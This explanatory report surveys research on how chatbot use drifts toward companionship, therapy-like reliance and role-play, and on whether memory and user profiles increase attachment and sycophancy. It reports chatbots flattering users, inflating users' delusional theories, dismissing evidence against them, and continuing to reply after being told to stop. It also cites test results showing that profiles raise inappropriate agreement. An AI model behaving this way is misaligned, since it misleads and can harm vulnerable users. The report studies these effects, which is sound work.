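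### What a single label leaves out

OpenAI's classifier puts each message in exactly one category, so it matters where OpenAI draws the lines. Its OpenAI instructions include examples, and several emotional ones end up outside the category for relationships and personal reflection:

- "Im feeling worried" goes under relationships and personal reflection.
- "Give me tips for reducing stress" goes under health, and so becomes practical guidance.
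- "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" goes under games and role play.
- A request for help with a letter to one's father goes under writing.

The category also includes messages with little emotion in them, such as a question about what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary. The true share of emotional use could therefore be higher or lower than 1.9 per cent, though it seems more likely to be higher. The Rutgers results suggest how much a single label can miss, since the share of conversations about health roughly doubled once the researchers stopped labelling each conversation only by its main subject.

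The classifier labels the user's latest message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Suppose a man spends half an hour describing his separation and then asks for a recipe. His conversation would count as cooking if OpenAI's software happened to select the recipe request.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the OpenAI team checked its classifier against human labels for only 149 conversations, and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another about the topic. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

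The share of chatbot conversations counted as being about mental health depends heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It found 1,317 conversations (0.21 per cent) in which a real, identifiable person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.9 per cent) that touched on mental health at all. The broader definition could include an essay on depression or a short story about a grieving widow, while the narrower one could miss someone who describes weeks without sleep but never asks for help.

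Rare topics are a further difficulty, because even a fairly accurate classifier can overestimate how common they are. In tests, McBain and colleagues' classifier caught 87 per cent of the mental-health conversations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 conversations were about mental health, the classifier would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag 49. It would put the share of mental-health conversations at 6.6 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

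At those rates, the classifier would flag 5 per cent of a collection that contained no mental-health conversations, which is about the same as the 4.9 per cent the researchers found with their broad definition. This comparison probably overstates the problem. The error rates come from a test of 370 conversations, in which the classifier must have flagged about 13 per cent, far more than in the full collection, so its false-alarm rate may have been lower across WildChat as a whole. But the 4.9 per cent is still much less certain than its narrow margin of error (4.84 to 4.95 per cent) suggests, because that margin covers only sampling error.

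Researchers can read the conversations in WildChat and check for mistakes. Inside a company, nobody reads the conversations, which protects users but hides errors. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups each study about 250,000 Claude conversations through an automated tool, and found that the results depended heavily on how a question was worded. The groups had first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on the Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

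### Who is missing from the records

OpenAI's figures leave out people under 18, people who have opted out of letting the company train on their messages, and people who have deleted their accounts. The 2025 paper also left out deleted conversations and anyone using ChatGPT without logging in. Each exclusion has a good reason, but people with something private to discuss may be more likely to delete a conversation or opt out. If so, OpenAI's figures understate emotional use, though none of these sources shows by how much.

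Young people are the largest known gap in the data. In a survey of American adolescents and young adults, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 19.2 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. Only 5.8 per cent of that group did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed. Of those who had asked, 63.3 per cent had told nobody, so volunteers for a research panel would probably share such conversations less readily than their other ones.

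Volunteers also differ from other users in less obvious ways. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in the two other datasets the researchers examined. The people in WildChat used a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and knew that their conversations would become public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they were probably more technical than most, and that a small number of very active users dominate the collection. It also points out that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic or pornographic content. OpenAI has no label for it, so an erotic story would presumably count as fiction.

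Surveys avoid most of these problems, since they can include people who would never share their conversations. But their results depend on what respondents remember and what they take "emotional support" to mean. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to word a message to an angry sister might or might not count that.

### How much of this was intended?

Judging by how OpenAI presents ChatGPT, very little of this use is unintended. When it announced the 2025 paper, OpenAI said that ChatGPT created value through "both personal and professional use". In a report on Signals, OpenAI (2026) cited studying, creativity and personal productivity as evidence that people were using it "more as a general-purpose assistant". OpenAI therefore advertises personal use, even though the shift from work to private life has changed the product's character a good deal in two years. Advice about a quarrel also fits easily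 within what it advertises. The doubtful uses are mostly romance and companionship, and OpenAI classifies the clearest example, the request for a girlfriend, in a category that made up 0.4 per cent of messages.

The answer is different if "intended" means allowed by the usage rules, but topic figures cannot measure how much use broke those rules. About 10 per cent of messages in the 2025 paper asked for tutoring or teaching. Some of those students were learning algebra and others may have been cheating, which OpenAI prohibits, but both would get the same label. The paper also left out banned accounts, whose owners had presumably broken the rules more often than most. The outside researchers found categories of prohibited use on Claude. Anthropic let them publish most of these, and altered or removed only those that described how users got round its safeguards. These changes affected fewer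 than 5 per cent of conversations in each study, but that is not an estimate of how many broke the rules.

How much of this use was intended depends on whether one looks at what people ask for or at what they come to feel. OpenAI says it does not want its assistant to seek emotional bonds. Asking for help after a bad day is consistent with that aim, and most messages about relationships probably are too. But a bond can form during conversations about anything, including homework, and sorting messages by topic will not detect it. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll, a third of those who used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes thought of their AI as a friend. That third is about 9 per cent of American adults, a much larger share than one would expect from the message counts.

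Some of that 9 per cent use companion apps, but probably most do not. Of the British adults who had turned to AI for company or support, 68 per cent had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5 per cent a companion app, or about 22 per cent and less than 2 per cent of all British adults. (Kirk and colleagues must mean the 68 and 5 per cent as shares of that group, since 68 per cent of all adults would be twice as many as reported any such use.)

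## How does one person's use move away from what the designers had in mind?

A person's use of a chatbot usually changes in small steps, and often the person notices only afterwards. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 adults who had used chatbots for companionship over a long period. One created a chatbot character to help with a new job in healthcare, a field they knew very little about. The participant and the character talked every day, the conversation strayed from work, and the participant recalled that "at one point, I started calling her a friend". Another began by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots, including Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT, for emotional support.

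### From a task to a relationship

Accounts like these tend to start with a practical task. To get a better answer, the person adds a personal detail, and the chatbot responds to that too, often with sympathy. The person comes back for more sympathy, at first on bad days and then out of habit. Later they may give the chatbot a name, a personality or a fixed role such as partner or therapist. This sequence is a composite, and few people describe every step.

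Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, interviewed 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. One father began by asking ChatGPT for general medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition. Such questions are hard to ask without describing one's family, and in time he was also confiding in the chatbot about the strain. Only about a third of the ChatGPT users reported such a change, and many of the others resisted it.

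People often mention personal details in ordinary use. In the donated ChatGPT histories that *Bowling with ChatGPT* examined, 35 per cent of conversations contained personal data, most often about places, family and friends, or health.

People seem to return to a chatbot because it is convenient. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said they became more invested in an AI partner because it was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. They made it part of their everyday activities and gradually talked to it for longer and more often.

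Users who name their chatbot tend to do so only after they have started talking to it differently. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, who had opened a ChatGPT account only to see what the fuss was about. The member began adding emoji, then "please" and "thank you", then terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom.

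Several researchers have divided this shift into stages. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses a model of human courtship to describe experimentation, escalation and bonding. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) groups users by whether they see the chatbot as a tool (instrumental), a confidant or emotional outlet (transitional), or a friend, partner or relative (relational). But the label "transitional" implies that people who confide in a chatbot will come to see it as something closer, and a person may confide in one for years without ever thinking of it as a friend. Not everyone starts with cautious exploration, either. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates skipped that stage and brought a wide range of matters to the chatbot almost at once.

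People can also use a chatbot less over time. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after deciding "I can do it on my own". Another talked to a companion chatbot less often and much less sexually after getting married, but still liked to check up on it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), one of two studies that measured change over time, surveyed people twice and compared the answers of the 331 who were still using chatbots the second time. The number who described companionship as part of their use rose from 173 to 217, or from 52 to 66 per cent. The number describing several types of use also rose, from 153 to 180, which suggests that many people added companionship to their existing uses. These figures are probably inflated because they leave out anyone who had stopped using chatbots.

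In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. Companionship made up only 5.7 per cent of the average participant's exchanges in May 2024 and 9.1 per cent a year later. The monthly share would rise even if people just wrote more, because each extra message is another chance to be counted as companionship. The researchers' software also counted much role-play as companionship. The period began with the release of GPT-4o, which made spoken conversation more natural, so some of the change probably came from the product.

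### Relationships that began by accident

The best-known figures on accidental relationships with chatbots come from Pataranutaporn and colleagues' study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that had more than 27,000 members. They collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to classify them. In 10.2 per cent of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally, while in 6.5 per cent the writer had sought it out. Most of the unintentional relationships (6.6 per cent of all posts) grew out of practical tasks, and the rest out of entertainment or curiosity.

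Only 16.7 per cent of posts, about 250, said how the relationship began, and about 61 per cent of those said it began by accident. Members who introduced themselves also followed a convention of stressing that they had not been looking for love. A romance that grew out of a poetry project is easier to defend to a sceptical relative than one the user had sought out, so some writers may have played down how much they wanted it. The sample also favours people who use general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products came up in 36.7 per cent of posts and Replika in 1.6 per cent, but Replika users have their own forum.

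Even if most such relationships begin by accident, only a small share of users may form one that way. Suppose that one in a thousand of 100 million assistant users, or 100,000 people, falls in love with the chatbot unintentionally. If another 100,000 people look for an AI partner and half of them find one, accidental relationships would outnumber deliberate ones by two to one, even though the people who went looking were 500 times as likely to end up in a relationship.

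### The assistant as therapist

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who used chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. The team interviewed all of them at the start. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a second interview at the end. The study was open to users of purpose-built therapy chatbots, but everyone who took part used a general-purpose assistant.

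Most participants first used chatbots for work, school assignments or planning, then moved on to relationship advice, venting and sometimes self-diagnosis. Vecchione and colleagues call this "relational drift". One participant could not remember how it had started: "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". This person noticed only when a conversation with the chatbot unexpectedly upset them.

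Cost and access explain part of the change. One participant had given up therapy because it was too expensive. Another could not afford $200 or the reduced rate that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, offered instead. Others had friends and even therapists but didn't want to be the person who always complains. Most participants used the chatbot to fill gaps, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable, without replacing the support they already had.

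Participants came to use the chatbot as a therapist, but without the usual limits of therapy. A therapy session ends after an hour or so, but the diaries recorded conversations of up to four hours, some of them held while cooking or working a shift. Two participants told the chatbot to stop talking, but it still replied. Therapists are also supposed to challenge a patient's account, whereas several participants complained that the chatbot agreed with everything, and some wrote standing instructions telling it not to flatter them. One said its questions had made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist afterwards had resolved the problem. People spoke so freely partly because the conversations felt private, but American health-privacy law does not cover them.

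The study shows how people can come to use an assistant as a counsellor, but not how often this happens, because everyone who volunteered already used one that way. Participants valued the support, and they kept using the assistant largely because they had nothing better.

### Long role-play

Role-play is an ordinary use of Character.AI, whose users create characters for one another to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analysed Reddit posts in which people described developing their own fiction with these characters, replaying plots they had seen, and putting a troubled television character through therapy. A single request for a story is just as ordinary with a general-purpose assistant. But a story can go on longer, and take up more of a person's attention, than the designers expected.

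*AI Fiction in the Wild* found fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. Some users, whom the researchers call "infinite story demanders", asked for versions of the same story for months. One returned more than 30 times to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage, changing details such as a scarf or a school. The user may have been dissatisfied with each version, or may have enjoyed that no two were the same.

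In *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), requests for stories make up only 10.8 per cent of the prompts classified from a later, larger release of WildChat. That paper counted prompts, whereas *AI Fiction in the Wild* counted whole conversations, and the two teams defined fiction separately. Sexually explicit material made up 43.5 per cent of the story prompts, compared with 8.5 per cent of WildChat as a whole.

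A story can turn into a relationship when the user keeps the same character across conversations, which takes work. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI save descriptions of how a partner speaks and give them to the chatbot again when the style drifts. One member described a document that listed the partner's mood, health, hunger and how well she had slept, each set by a random number before a chat so that she would vary. Someone who does this knows that the character is at least partly made up, but may still love it.

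### Theories that take over

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for everyday office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One user discussed drugs, psychiatric misdiagnosis and discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet.

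In the logs, a theory seems to grow when the user offers an idea and the chatbot restates it in more impressive language, adds to it and calls it important. The user then builds on the enlarged version. The chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and it sometimes dismissed evidence against those ideas.

These exchanges took up a lot of time. The 19 logs held 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, counting both sides. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a few very long conversations made up much of the total. Theorising also overlapped with attachment, and every log contained romantic messages from the user. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people may have turned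 romantic in conversations they were already absorbed in.

The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often long theorising leads to delusion. Someone who enjoys working out a theory of consciousness with Claude every evening, and shows no such signs, would not have been in the sample.

### Scripts and spirits

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, argued in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) that designers guess who will use a product, what those people can do and what they want, and build these guesses into the product. She called the result a script, because it assigns roles to people much as a film script does. One of her examples was a solar lighting kit meant for Africa. Its designers gave it non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires to stop users from damaging it, which also made the kit hard to fit to their rooms.

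A text box that accepts any request suggests almost no particular way of using it, but a chatbot's replies do. If the chatbot says it is glad to hear from the user, asks how the interview went and suggests what to discuss next, its replies give the user the role of someone in a continuing conversation. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from 30 to around 60 per cent after mid-2024. The share of users' messages that addressed it like a person stayed between 20 and 30 per cent, so the change came from ChatGPT's side of the conversation. The count of humanlike messages includes plain uses of "I", so it overstates how warm ChatGPT's messages were.

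Another reason Akrich's idea fits chatbots less well is that users write part of the script themselves by choosing a name, a tone and a role, whereas the designers of the lighting kit had finished their work before anybody switched it on. Yun and colleagues found that control of conversations with their companion chatbot, Day, shifted from one message to the next, as participants set limits and the chatbot steered.

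Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole, who studied software for group meetings, proposed a different test in 1994. They separated a technology's features from its "spirit", meaning the general aims and values that its design and presentation promote. People appropriate a technology faithfully when their use fits that spirit, and unfaithfully otherwise. If a company buys anonymous voting software so that junior staff can disagree safely, and a manager uses it to cut discussions short, the use is unfaithful even though the software works as designed. DeSanctis and Poole did not mean "unfaithful" as a criticism, since such a use may be an improvement.

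A chatbot's intended purpose still predicts how people mainly use it. Of Manoli and colleagues' interviewees, 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it chiefly as a productivity tool, and 14 of the 15 Replika users came chiefly for companionship. In the accompanying survey, 202 users ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the top score. Replika users gave "friend" an average of 13.0 and "tool" 7.8, while ChatGPT users gave "friend" 7.2 and "tool" 14.0. Use also moved away from the intended purpose in both directions. About half of the Replika interviewees had also used it for practical tasks, such as writing or language practice.

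The test works best where a maker has set a limit and users deliberately get round it. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, for example, exchange instructions and files for circumventing ChatGPT's restrictions on emotional attachment, which is plainly unfaithful to what OpenAI says it wants. It works badly when use changes gradually. The father who asked about his son's illness never got round a limit, and the designers of a general-purpose assistant might reasonably expect each of his messages, yet his use as a whole may have moved away from their aims.

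### When makers adopt what users do

DeSanctis and Poole thought that a technology's spirit is unsettled while the technology is new. Chatbot makers have often changed theirs by building features around what people were already doing:

- In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides students with questions and hints, after years in which students had used it to finish their homework.
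- In the same month, xAI added animated companions to Grok, its general-purpose assistant.
- In August 2025, Google launched Storybook, which writes and illustrates ten-page books in Gemini.
- In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions and records.

When a company turns an unintended use into an official feature, the feature is often more limited than the original use. Study mode helps students learn algebra but doesn't help a student who wants a finished essay, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. Companies also withdraw uses they once offered. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with characters for users under 18.

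Users can influence a chatbot's manner as well as its features. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for a time and to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The change to GPT-5 strengthened a quality that people in romantic relationships with ChatGPT value, though it was not an endorsement of those relationships.

### Choice or foreseeable result?

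Many people with AI partners say that they chose them. One retired member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that he was a grown man who could do as he pleased. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think any attempt to protect such users should respect that choice. People put effort into maintaining a character, which makes it hard to call them passive. Users also turn down many of a chatbot's suggestions. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the model suggested a next step in about 43 per cent of exchanges, and users took up fewer than half of the suggestions.

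Vecchione and colleagues argue that chatbot makers are responsible for users' dependence because it is foreseeable. If a company offers a warm, agreeable and always available chatbot to people who cannot afford therapy, some of them will come to depend on it, whether or not the company wanted that. On this view, a user's choice counts for less when the alternatives are poor. The study's participants often knew the risks and carried on, so a warning would not have helped them much.

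Bertina and Shakeri (2026) instead argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that chatbot advice creates a "responsibility gap", because responsibility is so spread out among model designers, service providers, regulators and users that nobody clearly answers for it. Their essay, which comes from an AI company, offers no new data. The argument is also weaker for gradual change than for a single bad answer, because a company can predict that some users will grow attached, even if it can't predict which accountant will come to believe he lives in a false universe. OpenAI's guidance on emotional bonds shows that the company expects some attachment.

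Designers can therefore foresee that some users will drift. It is much less clear how much of the drift comes from warm design and how much from unmet need combined with a chatbot that is always available. Vecchione and colleagues' interviews cannot separate these causes because nobody in the study used a less warm chatbot for comparison. The interviews also cannot establish why chatbots behave as they do. Participants noticed that replies often ended with a question and thought this was meant to keep them talking, but it might also have come from training on answers that people preferred. If people confided just as much in a brusque assistant, its maker would bear less blame for the tone but would still know that people were confiding in it.

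## How do chatbots tailor themselves to a user, and does tailoring create attachment?

In the best test so far, people came to feel closer to a chatbot over five days at about the same rate whether or not it had information about them. This does not support the assumption, common among researchers, that people become more attached to a chatbot when it has such information. However, personal information makes many language models more likely to agree with a user when they shouldn't, and this could lead to attachment indirectly.

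### Ways of tailoring a chatbot

Personalisation means using information about a user to fit a chatbot's answers to them. The simplest kind happens within a single conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, so someone who mentions being vegetarian should not get a beef stew recipe an hour later. A new conversation starts without that information unless the product carries some of it over.

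Products carry information over into new chats in several ways. Users can write standing instructions, such as "keep your answers short", which ChatGPT calls custom instructions. The company can store a profile summarising facts about the user, taken from a form or inferred from past use, and can keep a memory of earlier chats. Some assistants also use data from other services. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app tailors its answers using activity on Facebook and Instagram. Users know what their own instructions say but may have little idea what an assistant has taken from their searches.

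All these methods change only the text that the model receives. Developers can instead tune the model itself for one user, by training it further on the kinds of answer that user has preferred. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that people liked the answers of models tuned this way better than those of untuned models, including untuned models that received the user's information as text.

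### One message through a memory system

Suppose a man has fallen out with his brother over an unpaid loan. Last month he told his chatbot that a brother should never ask for money back, and the chatbot disagreed. Today he opens a new conversation and types, "Should I talk to my brother before the wedding?"

The software first looks for relevant notes. It turns the user's message into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for each stored note, and picks the notes whose lists are most similar to the message's. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test system that picked the three closest passages. Other systems skip the search and supply every stored note.

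Next, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the notes and the man's question into a prompt, the full text the model will receive. The instructions often include rules for using the notes. In one experiment, Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to use only relevant details and to work them in without drawing attention to them. If the user liked quiet places, the model was to recommend the library as a quiet spot to study, without mentioning that it knew the preference.

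When the model writes its answer, a note affects it in the same way as any other text in the prompt, because the model has no separate store of memories to consult. The effect can be large. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. After adjusting for length, the models they examined gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Memory systems also returned notes when nothing stored was relevant to the question.

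After the conversation, a model turns the transcript into new notes. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to record details, for example that someone "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than that they like fondue. The model then merged the new notes with the old summary. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR, an emotional-support companion that writes up to 150 words each evening about the user's recurring concerns, their corrections and how earlier advice turned out.

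A note has to be much shorter than the conversation it comes from, so it leaves out a lot. In the man's case, the system might save "believes brothers should never ask for money back" but not the chatbot's objection. When he asks about the wedding, the model would then receive his opinion without the argument against it.

### The "Tailored to you" trial

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran a trial to find out what personalisation does to people over several days. Participants first spent about 26 minutes on a questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, hobbies, goals and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three chatbots:

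- The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory chatbot received a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations.
- The survey chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the participant's questionnaire.

On each of five days, participants talked to their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic in their relationships. They began with what they valued in a healthy relationship and ended by planning a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the drop-out rate was similar in the three groups. The analysis covers 992 of them.

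The table compares each personalised group with the control group, using Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot knew them | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Closeness, averaged over the sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Liking for the chatbot | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
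| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Willingness to act on its advice, first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Thinking it acceptable to ask chatbots for advice | −0.23* | −0.16* |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, so its lack of effect on closeness can't be explained by a treatment too weak to detect. They rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures, which ranged from showing them and the chatbot as separate to showing them almost merged. The average rating rose by 0.15 points a session (d = 0.19), with no reliable difference between the groups. Over the five sessions, the average was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a survey profile.

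The figure of 0.19 needs care because the researchers divided the rise by the scatter left after allowing for each person's own level and trend, and that scatter is only about half as wide as the differences between people. By the more usual measure, the rise over the whole trial would be a d of roughly 0.3. People also varied a lot, and if individual trends follow a bell curve, the trial's figures imply that about three people in ten felt less close to the chatbot as the days went on.

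The results rule out an average difference in closeness of more than about 0.3 points between either personalised group and the control group. They are less conclusive about how quickly closeness grew. Within the margin of error, memory could have added up to 0.09 points a session to the rise of 0.15. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in five days but would matter if it continued for months.

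### Reliance, disclosure and other people's advice

At the end of the trial, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, believing that they would earn more for valid ones. They could open a box of 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average, which was reasonable. The suggestions were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with relationships, so the task tested whether personalisation makes people less critical of AI in general, not whether they rely too heavily on a chatbot that has information about their lives.

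Memory had a clearer effect on what people revealed. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count statements in which participants disclosed a feeling, opinion, experience or fact about themselves. The count rose by about 0.16 a session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. The difference is small, and averaged over all five sessions it just missed the usual threshold for significance (3.34 disclosures with memory, 3.04 without). The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. The memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did, so people may tell a chatbot more about themselves without noticing.

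The researchers also asked people before and after the trial how comfortable they would be taking a personal problem to an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, or a chatbot. Comfort with all three kinds of people fell in the control and memory groups. In the survey group, comfort with acquaintances also fell, but comfort with friends and experts held steady. The difference from the control group was clear for experts but fell slightly short of statistical significance for friends.

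Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person, but they did not test this explanation. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the fall may have another cause. Spending five days thinking about grievances and difficult conversations might make anyone less keen to confide in other people.

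### Lower trust before any memory existed

On the first day, people who used the memory chatbot were less willing than the control group to act on its advice, and the difference was almost as large for them as for people whose chatbot had a full profile. Memory cannot have caused the first-day difference, because the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on.

Differences in the chatbots' hidden instructions probably caused this. Both personalised chatbots were instructed to avoid generic answers and work in personal details, even on the day one of them had none to use. Their published instructions also include a line about matching the user's tone, which the control version lacks. Akbulut and colleagues mention the different instructions in a footnote. In their main discussion, they suggest instead that people found it intrusive for a chatbot to know things about them so early,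 but this does not explain the result for the memory group.

Every comparison with the control group therefore combines the effect of personal information with the effect of different instructions. If the instructions put people off, they could have hidden a small increase in closeness due to memory. The memory and survey groups shared most of their instructions, so comparing them largely avoids this problem. Closeness did not differ between those groups either (d = 0.05), but that comparison can only show whether one kind of personalisation works better than the other.

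The gap in willingness to act on advice narrowed later, especially in the survey group. People in all three groups became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice and came to find it more competent and useful. They also became more accepting of befriending a chatbot or telling it intimate things. Most of the changes in the trial therefore came with repeated use.

### How far the trial applies to ordinary use

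Five days is a short time to form a bond, and the memory chatbot had at most four earlier conversations to draw on. Someone who has used ChatGPT every evening for a year has given it far more material. Longer studies of memory are much weaker. Quan and colleagues followed 19 people who used PAIR for 14 days. Participants rated its guidance as more helpful over time, but the number of sessions a day showed no reliable trend. Everyone in the study used a chatbot with memory, so the results cannot show what memory contributed.

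Participants in the DeepMind trial also did not choose what to talk about. The daily topics kept the groups' conversations comparable, and one might expect memory to matter for relationship advice. But people who confide in a chatbot decide when to bring something up, and often return to the same problem for weeks. A chatbot that can keep track of that problem over time may affect them differently from one that summarises five separate exercises.

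Payment is a more serious problem. Participants earned $20 an hour, received a bonus for finishing, and had to leave the trial if they missed a day. Their attendance therefore cannot show whether memory makes people want to come back, which is a large part of what people mean when they call a chatbot habit-forming. The trial measured closeness, but not whether anyone missed the chatbot afterwards or found it hard to stop.

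The chatbots also had instructions not to reveal that they held a summary or profile. Openly recalling something the user had said, for example by asking how yesterday's talk with a sister went, might have a stronger effect than using a remembered detail in advice without mentioning it. The trial did not cover connected apps or models tuned to one user.

### Does personal information make chatbots more agreeable?

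Personalisation could still lead to attachment by making chatbots more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If people return to a chatbot that takes their side, this would encourage dependence without making anyone feel better known. There is a good deal of evidence that personal information increases sycophancy, nearly all of it from tests on models rather than on people.

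Jain and colleagues used real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent an average of 90 messages to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the writer's part. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

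| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

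These conflicts had not happened to the students, so little in their profiles justified kinder answers. For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information. Llama 4 Scout's result with full histories is less reliable than the others, because the researchers had to discard 38 per cent of those histories after the model produced gibberish.

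Models can also adopt a user's point of view without praising the user. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political subjects, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Chat history alone made no significant difference. The explanations matched a student's views more closely only when the model could infer the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

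### Profiles

A chatbot is sometimes right to agree with a user. It may have good reason, for example, to accept what a nurse says about her ward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or doubt. The Meta team produced 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and tested 14 models.

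Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and mathematics questions lowered the rate slightly. The models were therefore responding to information that fitted the user rather than to extra text alone.

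The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Differences between models were much larger, with rates ranging from 0.2 to 48 per cent without any profile, so a user's choice of chatbot could easily matter more than whether its memory is switched on. Because the researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, the 7-point effect is not an estimate of how often profiles mislead people in ordinary use.

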